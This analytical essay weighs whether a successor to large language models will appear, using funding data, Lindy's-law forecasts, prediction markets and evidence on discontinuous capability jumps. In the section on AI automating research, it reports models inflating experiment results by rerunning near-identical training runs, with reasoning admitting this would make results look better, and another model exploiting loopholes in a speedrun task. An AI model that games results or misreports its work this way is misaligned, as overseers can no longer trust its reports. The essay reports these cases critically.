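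Newer evidence suggests the narrowing has continued. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the vocabulary of papers published between 2015 and 2025. Computer science papers became more alike at an almost constant rate, while physics and mathematics papers barely changed. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute computer science's convergence to the field gathering around deep learning and generative AI. The trend began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Some of it may reflect changes in format, because the share of computer science papers that follow one standard seven-section order rose from 1% to 19%. Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases from biomedical papers but report no such correction for computer science.

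*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers five publication venues. At one that specialises in language processing, the number of papers on LLMs rose from almost none before 2022 to about 445 in 2025. The number of papers on many older topics stayed roughly the same, so those topics' share of the total fell.

All of these studies count research topics, which are a poor guide to the methods researchers use. A paper that applies a transformer to medical scans adds a topic but no rival method. LLMs now perform translation, one of the topics that stopped growing, so its loss of share is weak evidence that researchers have abandoned other ways of building AI.

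Industry's share of AI research is easier to measure. Klinger and colleagues found that companies accounted for about 10% of participation in AI papers, ten times their share in other fields. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites work by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson showing that 70% of new PhDs went straight into industry and that companies built all ten of the largest models in 2023. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found a widening divide between universities and companies from 2021 to early 2025, with little collaboration between them. It did not establish whether their research topics were also diverging.

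Industry's dominance doesn't necessarily make research less original. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which papers from industrial teams were more cited and more likely to be disruptive. Lack of compute can also push academics towards methods that need less of it. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that groups without industrial-scale compute can still study smaller models and more efficient techniques. But they can't easily show that a promising technique keeps working at scale, which a company would want to know before adopting it.

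### Where the money for alternatives is going

Economic theory gives some support to DeepMind's point about incentives. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which researchers crowd into the leading technology even though society would gain from continued work on a second one.

Yet funding for alternatives has grown quickly while LLMs have improved. According to Radical Ventures, venture funding for model developers other than the leading laboratories stayed below $1 billion a quarter until early 2024 and has risen steeply since. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have helped by showing investors that a research group could become a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

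Investors call the new companies neolabs, start-ups that put research before products. The best known is Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta. He considers LLMs a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He wants to build world models, which he says let an AI agent predict the consequences of its actions. His preferred design, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. AMI's systems are also meant to have persistent memory (Smith, 2025).

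| Company | Money | What it would change | Level affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Learns to predict events in the physical world | Language-model recipe |
| Odyssey | €267 million round | Learns to simulate the physical world | Language-model recipe |
| Ineffable Intelligence | At least $1 billion | Learns from trial and error in simulators instead of human text | Language-model recipe |
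| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion | Needs less data and compute for training | Recipe, and perhaps large-scale computing |
| Flourish | Seeking about $500 million in May 2026 | Borrows ideas from the brain to save energy | Perhaps architecture and large-scale computing |

The sums for AMI and Odyssey come from Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) and The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Radical Ventures lists Ineffable among the companies that have raised at least $1 billion. The last two rows are based on Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026).

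As far as their public plans show, all the companies in the table still rely on learning, so DeepMind could count any of them as part of the current paradigm. Counting them that way makes it easier to say that the paradigm has no rival.

Even Flapping Airplanes is less of a threat to large-scale computing than its aim suggests. Its co-founder Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data, and the company plans to sell its technology to other AI companies. Shah and colleagues conceded this incentive, that rising costs make efficiency more valuable. But technology that gets more out of each chip could most help the companies that own the most chips.

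Rival approaches have produced limited results so far. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes late-May preprints from LeCun's circle that supported JEPA's aim but showed that current models are still brittle. Flapping Airplanes has no product. Begeek's *World models* (2026), a French report, says that the leading world-model companies won't discuss their products and that even some of their suppliers don't know what they are making. It attributes the silence to fear that competitors would copy them.

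Neolabs' high valuations aren't good evidence that their methods work. The investment firm Leonis Capital compares the pricing of neolabs to an auction for researchers who have left big companies (reported in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具*, 2026). DeepMind's claim that no mature rival exists therefore still holds at the end of 2026.

Whether rivals are starved of money depends on the comparison. Radical Ventures reports that neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, compared with nearly $400 billion for the leading laboratories. The nine largest cloud companies spend $15 billion on buildings and equipment in less than six days. Some of the neolabs' $15 billion also went to teams that left leading laboratories but may still use the same methods. Leonis counts $94.3 billion across 119 neolabs since 2024, but its total includes robotics and scientific applications.

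OpenAI and Anthropic together raised only $5.3 billion in the seven years from OpenAI's founding to the launch of ChatGPT. By that standard, investors have given companies pursuing rival approaches plenty of money to test their ideas. It may not be enough to compete if an idea works, because the cost of training a leading model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024, according to an estimate that Shah and colleagues cite.

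### Who would benefit from a method that worked?

A large company can profit from a new method it didn't invent. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained it. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic had all released reasoning models. Their use of the older way of training hadn't prevented them from adopting a new one.

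Building compute takes longer than copying a method. A one-gigawatt data centre costs tens of billions of dollars and takes one to two years to build. Suppose a start-up publishes a better method and immediately raises enough money to build one. If the leading companies need five months to copy the method, they can run it at full scale 7 to 19 months before the start-up can. On this argument, heavy investment locks in the leading companies but leaves them free to change methods.

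The start-up could rent chips instead, but Radical Ventures says that guaranteed access to compute over several years is now harder to get than capital. Neolabs typically spend well over half their money on compute. Many therefore make deals with cloud companies or with Nvidia, which then share in the profits of any breakthrough.

New firms can still reach the frontier, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's concentration, points out that they did so through partnerships with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The companies that own the data centres may therefore be harder to displace than those that develop the models.

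Reasoning training was unusually easy to copy, though. It built on existing language models, ran on the same chips and used reinforcement learning, which all the leading laboratories already knew. The investment firm NEA says developers of open-weight models have reproduced every architectural advance of the past three years, but its examples, such as mixture-of-experts, also extended language models. A world model trained on years of robot data might take much longer to reproduce, especially if its developers kept the details secret.

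Large companies are also buying shares in possible successors. Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD have backed Odyssey, Nvidia and Samsung have invested in AMI, and Alphabet's venture fund GV has invested in Flapping Airplanes. These stakes cost little compared with a data centre, and they give the companies some protection against a method they have reason not to develop themselves.

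### When the inventor needs little compute

A very efficient method would give a start-up a better chance. Suppose the leading company has 1,000 units of compute and a start-up has 10. The new method would have to be 100 times as efficient for the start-up to draw level. If it is 200 times as efficient, the start-up's 10 units can do what used to take 2,000, and it takes the lead. But once the leading company copies the method, its 1,000 units can do what used to take 200,000, and it is ahead by a factor of 100 again.

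The start-up's lead would last longer if it kept the method secret, or if its system was good enough to speed up its own research before anyone else caught up. The lead would also last longer if the method stopped improving beyond 10 units, because the larger company's extra compute would then let it serve more customers but wouldn't give it a better model. A small group could develop a method like that without large investors. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a future paradigm to need far less compute than LLMs do.

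### Did cloud companies steer the field towards scale?

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, argues that AI could have developed in many ways, including some that use less power. She thinks it is no accident that the industry "locked into this large-scale AI paradigm" while cloud companies dominated its laboratories, because those companies could afford it more easily than smaller competitors.

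The timing fits her account, but it would also fit if scaling worked best and therefore attracted the companies that could pay for it. Radical Ventures describes OpenAI's decision to scale up the transformer as a bet its researchers made before anyone had shown it would succeed. Cloud companies could still have strengthened that commitment later by offering compute to laboratories that wanted to scale.

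The AI Now Institute's own analysis of DeepSeek complicates the claim about motives. When DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model in January 2025, the institute argued that cloud companies would profit if compute stayed scarce, because they controlled the supply, and also if models became more efficient, because they could serve more customers at lower cost. They therefore have little reason to suppress an efficient method, as long as demand grows enough to fill their data centres.

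Chip makers are more exposed. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day on the DeepSeek news, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Nvidia has nevertheless become the most active corporate investor in new model developers, including some that are trying to build AI that needs fewer chips.

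## How likely is a new paradigm, and how soon?

Start-ups have money to look for a successor to today's methods, and the largest companies could probably copy one that worked. Nobody has a good theory of when such a method will appear. Forecasters mostly reason from how long the present methods have lasted, how often breakthroughs have come and what experts think.

### Lindy's law

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimates a 25% chance of an advance as revolutionary as transformers and LLMs within three years, and a 25% chance of one as big as deep learning within five. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. He dates transformers and LLMs to nine years ago, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an equally revolutionary advance. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so he expects an advance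 that big to take about sixteen more.

These figures follow from the assumption that we are looking at the technology at a random moment in its life, with every moment equally likely. Suppose it has led for t years. It will lead for at least s more if those t years make up no more than t/(t+s) of its whole life. Since we are equally likely to be at any point in that life, the chance that it will lead for at least s more years is t/(t+s).

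Transformers have a 9/18, or 50%, chance of lasting nine more years. Their chance of lasting three more is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance that they are replaced within three years is 25%. They also have a 10% chance of lasting another 81 years. Because the distribution is so skewed, Alexander can't find the 25% point by halving the median.

| Latest advance of this size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of the next one | 50% chance | Chance within five years |
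|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years 4 months | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

The choice of row affects the estimate far more than the formula does. We should expect AGI soon if it needs one more step as large as reasoning models, but a long wait if it needs a replacement for neural networks. The table also implies that the next advance will end the previous one's lead, which is often wrong. For example, developers built reasoning models out of transformers rather than replacing them.

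We can't really test the rule against the past. Seven years passed between deep learning and the transformer. Applying Lindy's law in the first half of that period would have put the next advance too early, and applying it in the second half would have put it too late. The same is true of a gap of any length, so the rule is right on average by construction and misleads only if we apply it at an unusual moment.

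Alexander regards the Lindy estimate as "a useful upper bound" on the wait for a new paradigm. In most fields, he says, growing numbers of researchers roughly make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the time between advances stays about the same. But AI has gained researchers at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems may soon add to their number.

To see how much this might matter, we can measure a technology's age in researcher-years instead of calendar years. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every three years. The next 2.7 years would then contain as much work as the last nine, so the median wait for an advance like the transformer would fall from nine years to 2.7. But most of those researchers work on LLMs. If the number looking for alternatives had stayed constant, the median would still be nine years.

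### Estimating a yearly rate

Under Lindy's law, the chance of replacement in any one year falls as a technology ages. We could assume instead that advances arrive at a constant average rate. If that rate is r per year, the chance of at least one advance within s years is 1 − e^(−rs). We can estimate several possible values of r from the dates on Alexander's list.

| Advances counted | Rate per year | 50% chance of the next one | Chance within five years |
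|---|---|---|---|
| All three since deep learning (2017, 2022, 2024) | 0.19 | 3.7 years | 61% |
| Only the transformer, since 2010 | 0.06 | 11 years | 27% |
| Deep learning and the transformer, since 1967 | 0.03 | 20 years | 16% |

The figure in the first row may be too high because recent advances look bigger now than they will in fifty years. Alexander lists nothing between 1967 and 2010, although researchers first combined backpropagation with image networks in that period.

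The second row is close to the Lindy estimate of 36%, but it depends on a single event. With one event in sixteen years, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of another within five years runs from 1% to 82%, so history alone can't rule out either an imminent change or a very distant one.

Lock-in and research effort both change the rate. In the second row, the five-year chance is 27%. If lock-in halved the number of good ideas that companies test at scale, that chance would fall to 14%. If instead twice as many people looked for alternatives and found twice as many, it would rise to 46%. If both happened, it would stay at 27%.

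The rate may also depend on whether scaling LLMs still works. Alexander argues that leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with more computing. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out existing proposals. Suppose the yearly chance of a change is 2% while scaling works and 30% once it has stopped. The five-year chance is then about 10% if scaling continues throughout and 83% if it stops tomorrow, so forecasting the next paradigm mainly requires forecasting whether scaling will stall.

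This argument is plausible for the language-model recipe but too strong for the architecture. Moonshot used linear attention for most of Kimi K3's layers while transformers were still improving, because it processes long texts with less compute.

### A bet on the transformer

In 2022 Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, made a public bet with Jonathan Frankle of Harvard. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model holds the state of the art on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Rush took the other side partly because of S4, a forerunner of the Mamba layers now used in some hybrid models.

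By October of that year, Rush already expected to lose. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, he essentially forecast lock-in. He explained that companies training very large models have to plan years ahead and so avoid major changes, even if a better architecture exists. He also expected chip makers to build the transformer into their hardware, which would make alternatives harder to explore.

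The bet was still open in early December 2026. Forecasters on two websites have favoured Frankle, but by very different margins. Metaculus has hosted almost the same question since May 2024. Its forecast for Frankle's side rose from 72% that year to 90% in 2025 and reached 98% late that year, though from only 19 forecasters. Traders using play money on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* gave Frankle a 64% chance in spring 2026.

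Some of that gap may come from doubt about what counts as a transformer. One trader asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that they count if the experts are transformers. In the podcast, Rush wasn't sure whether diffusion models built mostly from transformer blocks would count. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which have since become much more common.

Other forecasting questions define the term more fully. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lets a transformer-like model combine attention with recurrent or convolutional layers. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention to be the main way the model relates tokens to each other, but linear attention counts. Kimi K3 would qualify under both definitions. Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which relies mainly on Mamba-2 layers, would qualify under the first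 but might not under the second.

Frankle will probably win the bet, since a judge is likely to accept hybrids as transformer-like. His win would be weak evidence for lock-in, because the definition of "transformer-like" has widened to include many of the changes in model design. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their designs secret, so a judge would have to assume that their models contain attention.

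### Do experts think scaling is enough?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies. According to The Decoder, 53% were from North America.

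The survey accompanied a study by 24 researchers, which ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025 according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). They found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked humanlike memory for particular events. AAAI (2025) also has a chapter on the diversity of research approaches.

The 76% isn't a forecast of a new paradigm. Someone who expects AGI to come from new algorithms and more computing could reasonably say that scaling up current approaches won't be enough, even though those algorithms would belong to the present paradigm under Google DeepMind's definition. The question also didn't cover when AGI would arrive. Reasoning models were new at the time, so respondents had seen little of what they could do, and few respondents worked at the companies training them.

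A newer forecast is less pessimistic about present methods, but it concerns architecture. In early 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 44% chance that the first AGI would be a transformer, even counting models with linear attention. They presumably expect AGI to take long enough for the architecture to change.

Some company leaders also expect a successor to the transformer. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that researchers can still find a new architecture, which the paper says could bring as large a gain as the transformer did over older recurrent networks. In June 2026, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to lead its architecture research. Google had brought him back only two years earlier in a deal worth about $2.7 billion, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026).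 This suggests that leading companies are still looking for new architectures, but it doesn't show that they are close to finding one.

### Could AI find the next paradigm?

If AI systems could invent new methods themselves, past rates of discovery would be a poor guide to future rates. The research group Epoch AI tested whether they can by asking models to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that they had never seen. SDPO is a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

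In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to try to beat a strong existing method. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their reasoning included statements that this would make the results look better than they were. A company that used these models for research would have to check everything they reported.

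Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra came closest to solving the task by building on a partial version of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved it, which suggests that carrying out an idea is difficult, as well as thinking of one.

The test covers only one invention, SDPO, which is a small improvement within the language-model recipe. A model that can't match it is unlikely to invent a replacement for the recipe without help. But Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

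AI does better when the goal is narrow and easy to measure. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts four recent improvements that contestants made with help from AI. People made the deeper improvements, including Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters that cut training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. In a similar contest with a small image classifier, Claude Fable 5 got the best result but exploited loopholes in the task, as the title of *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* indicates.

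These narrower abilities can still speed up a whole company. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

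Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). The result surprised even well-informed forecasters such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

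It isn't clear that using AI to speed up research would bring a new paradigm closer. If AI doubled the speed of all research, the Lindy median for an advance like the transformer would fall from nine years to four and a half. But if it mainly speeds up work with clear measures of success, it will help improve LLMs more than it helps find alternatives. Those alternatives would then have to catch up with LLMs that are improving faster. This would be a new source of increasing returns, since better LLMs would make it easier to improve LLMs.

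The evidence so far fits the second possibility better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. As long as people do this, a change of paradigm will depend on what they choose to fund. AI could still help by making unusual ideas cheaper to test.

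### Estimates and signs to watch

The chance of a change by the end of 2031 depends heavily on the level. Some of the strongest open models no longer use full attention in most layers, so most leading models will more likely than not stop using it too. The Lindy and constant-rate figures for an advance as big as the transformer suggest about a 30% chance that the language-model recipe will be replaced, though 15% or 60% would also be easy to defend. The chance that learning itself will be replaced is much lower, probably under 10%, since even multi-layer networks have lasted 59 years.

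Several developments should change these estimates.

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | What should raise the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of changing a trained model's architecture | Under 1% of the original training cost in Amazon's tests | A leading company converts its best model |
| Results from rival methods | Early world models are still brittle | A rival trained at several sizes improves faster with compute than an LLM does |
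| Returns from scaling LLMs | Still strong | Two generations in a row use far more compute and gain little |
| AI inventing methods | 15% of one human method's gain | A model matches several methods it hasn't seen |
| Compute for rival approaches | Neolabs have raised $15 billion, leading laboratories nearly $400 billion | A company trains a rival system with as much compute as a leading LLM |

The first sign concerns only the architecture. *Can we change an AI model's architecture without retraining it from scratch?* (Zancato, 2026) describes Priming, a technique that reuses a trained transformer's weights in a more efficient design that can process up to twice as much text in the same time. Like the converters that help new technologies overcome lock-in, Priming lets a company change the design and keep most of what it paid for in training.

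The best evidence on whether the current recipe will be replaced would be a rival's results at several model sizes, because they would show whether it was catching up with LLMs before it overtook them. Hiring, funding and valuations are weaker signs, since they mostly reflect what people hope to find.

A few years without a breakthrough should change the estimates much less. If nothing as big as the transformer arrives by the end of 2028, Lindy's law would lower the chance of such a breakthrough in the following five years only from 36% to 31%.

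## Would a new paradigm bring a sudden jump in capability?

If a successor to LLMs improved gradually, developers could test each version and correct their mistakes before building the next. They would have much less chance to do so if the successor went from a laboratory curiosity to the most capable AI in the world within a few months.

### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the previous trend predicted. Suppose a technology scores 600 and has been improving by two points a year. At that rate, it would take 100 years to reach 800. If a new version scores 800 after only five years, it has come 95 years early, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departs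 from the earlier trend.

The group examined 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the strength of chess programs. It found ten events that caused a large, robust discontinuity in at least one trend. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive. About a third of the trends contained such a discontinuity, but the average rate was only one per trend every thousand years.

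Even these figures are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledged that its cases were heavily skewed towards large discontinuities because it had looked for them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found apparently big jumps in 12 of a separate sample of 50 technologies. The paper's guess is that closer study would confirm a third of the 12, or 8% of the sample.

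The likelihood of a discontinuity also depends on what the trend measures. Of the 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 73 were in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. The six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had only two in total, neither large. General ability in AI is more like what those six trends measured. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of even ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

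But ten years is a long time in AI. The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, which would be more than a millionfold in ten years. A method that suddenly made training 1,000 times as efficient would equal about five years of that growth, so AI Impacts wouldn't count it. The study therefore provides little evidence about jumps of two to five years, which could still leave safety researchers badly unprepared.

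### What the transformer changed

The closest precedent is the transformer's replacement of recurrent networks. A 2024 estimate suggested that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most of this gain may come from just two inventions, rather than from a steady stream of them.

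They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of these changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at this scale.

They then trained a modern transformer, a transformer with older components, and an LSTM (the standard recurrent network before 2017) at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The two transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, while the LSTM improved more slowly. Ten times as much compute cut the modern transformer's avoidable error by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%.

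That small difference builds up as training runs grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute used by a typical notable model in 2023, though the largest models used far more.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
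|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

Influential advice from 2020 was to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. In 2022, researchers showed that this was a mistake and that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. The rebalancing made little difference in small training runs but much more in large ones.

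A new method can look ordinary at first and have a huge lead later. Suppose an old method and a new one both have an error of 8 with one unit of compute, but the old one needs 1,000 times as much compute to halve its error and the new one needs only 100 times as much.

| Target error | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Advantage of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | None |
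| 4 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 times |
| 2 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 times |

A researcher with one unit of compute would see no reason to switch, but a company with a million units would halve its error by switching. Without switching, the company would need 1,000 times as much compute to get the same improvement.

At the scale of 2017 models, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM, equivalent to about three years of growth in compute. Much of its advantage appeared only as companies trained larger models. Comparing each year's models with an LSTM would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody had invented anything since the transformer, so a smooth trend can result from a single large step.

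Gundlach and colleagues' exact figures are very uncertain, though they make a stronger case that the transformer's advantage grows. Their LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% moves the total gain from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at one point. They also didn't test the effect of data. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the measured progress, partly because models have recently improved without much growth in training compute.

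### Why large data centres could make a jump bigger

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up. A new method might not need that time, because companies already own the data centres. Forecasters use the term "compute overhang" for existing compute that a new method could use immediately.

Heavy investment in LLMs can delay the discovery of a successor but still bring it to full scale sooner. Suppose researchers show at the start of 2030 that a new method works, using a ten-thousandth of the compute of a leading LLM. If its compute then had to grow at the usual 4.1 times a year, it would reach the LLM's scale in the middle of 2036. With the chips already in place, a year of increasingly large tests might be enough. Even if the industry's focus on LLMs delayed the discovery until 2033, the method could then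 reach full scale in 2034, more than two years earlier than if it had been discovered in 2030 without the data centres.

The delay could also make the jump bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that would make training three times as efficient today but 100 times as efficient if researchers found it later, when they had more compute.

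Aircraft brought a similar jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that planes had been getting faster since 1903 but didn't have the range to make the crossing. The first plane to fly across without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships, so sixteen years of gradual improvement in speed appeared in the transatlantic record all at once.

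An overhang of existing chips would cause a sudden jump only if the new method can run on them and engineers know how to scale it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that finding the best settings for another architecture could take years, as it did for transformers. Companies could also make the jump smaller by regularly testing rival methods at several sizes. Forethought argues that more compute makes a better method easier to recognise, since with the compute available in 2026 even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

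### Byrnes's case for a very large jump

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a much bigger jump, and one that wouldn't need large data centres for training. He thinks a small group will eventually build AI that learns the way the human brain does. Once it does anything impressive, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, able to work things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. This might take up to two years, or happen within a single training run. He expects such a paradigm to arrive in 5 to 25 years, a range that includes the Lindy estimate for an advance like the transformer.

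He sees the cortex, the outer part of the brain, as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated many times and simple enough for the small human genome to encode. People with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah later invented science and computers. He concludes that a compact and very general learning algorithm exists, and that nobody has worked out how to reproduce it.

Byrnes guesses that about one consumer graphics card could be enough to train this algorithm to human level and run it. That would be roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train leading LLMs in 2022. He bases this guess on his views about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the essay.

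Byrnes expects the final stage to be short because the two kinds of AI learn differently. LLMs become useful early by imitating human writing, but a brain-like system would have to build up its own understanding, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Few people would pay attention to such a system until it could do intellectual work that LLMs can't. Byrnes thinks any obstacle serious enough to keep it from superintelligence would also have kept it from getting that far.

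This jump wouldn't depend on AI improving itself, though self-improvement could make it faster. Existing data centres would still matter. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the new system.

### Why early versions might be poor

A school of thought associated with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano holds that valuable technologies usually improve gradually, because people find and use weaker versions first. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when there is a lot of money to be made. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases, but neither had anything like the research spending AI has now. The cortex is better evidence that a powerful algorithm remains undiscovered, but it isn't evidence about whether researchers will find it all at once or in stages.

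In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that the first versions of a new paradigm would be inefficient. He expects that a weaker system, trained on a large cluster, could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. Developers could also combine early versions with LLMs, which would make the change more gradual. He noted that the central ideas behind LLMs would fit in a 30-page guide but still took years to develop.

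Greenblatt also estimated that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from a skilled human level to far beyond the best players. Finding 300 times as much compute would take years if the first brain-like system filled a data centre, but a company could find it in an afternoon if the system ran on one graphics card. So his estimate is a strong objection only if Byrnes is wrong about how much compute such a system would need.

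Another commenter argued that evolution must have built the brain from many small improvements, each useful by itself, so researchers should find useful partial versions too. Byrnes replied that a partial version could work without doing anything LLMs can't already do. This is plausible for a commercial product, but researchers studying the method would still see it improve, so the jump could surprise investors and governments more than it surprised them.

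A third objection is that several architectures, including Mamba and newer recurrent networks, match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. This is good evidence that another change of architecture wouldn't bring a big jump, but weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects a different way of learning and these networks also learn mainly by predicting text.

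Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from the history of LLMs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) estimates that, leaving aside better data and a few other changes, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised training efficiency less than tenfold. He takes this as a sign that researchers get close to the best version of a method soon after they find it, though he doesn't consider the evidence very strong. But transformers needed years of growing compute and better data to reach their current capability. A brain-like system could skip those years only if it needed little of either, so Byrnes's argument again depends on his guess about compute.

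### Would a successor continue the old trend?

Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes "approximate continuity". Shah and colleagues expect general capabilities to rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, though not necessarily with time. If AI systems did much more of the research, capabilities could leap within a few months and the assumption would still hold. The plan allows for some surprises, as long as they are rare, affect only narrow skills and don't take a model from failing at a task to doing it reliably in one step.

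Shah and colleagues have good evidence from LLMs. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the model's training compute. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to over 90% on a task, and in the two they describe, compute increased about tenfold.

Shah and colleagues also argue that when thousands of researchers work on many parts of a problem, a breakthrough in one part has a limited effect on the whole. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they could explain to one change, which is evidence against this argument. An overhang would also violate the assumption of continuity, since a new method could raise capabilities sharply while compute stayed the same. Shah and colleagues accept that a large enough paradigm shift might not follow the historical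 pattern. Their evidence therefore supports continuity within the present paradigm much better than across a change of paradigm.

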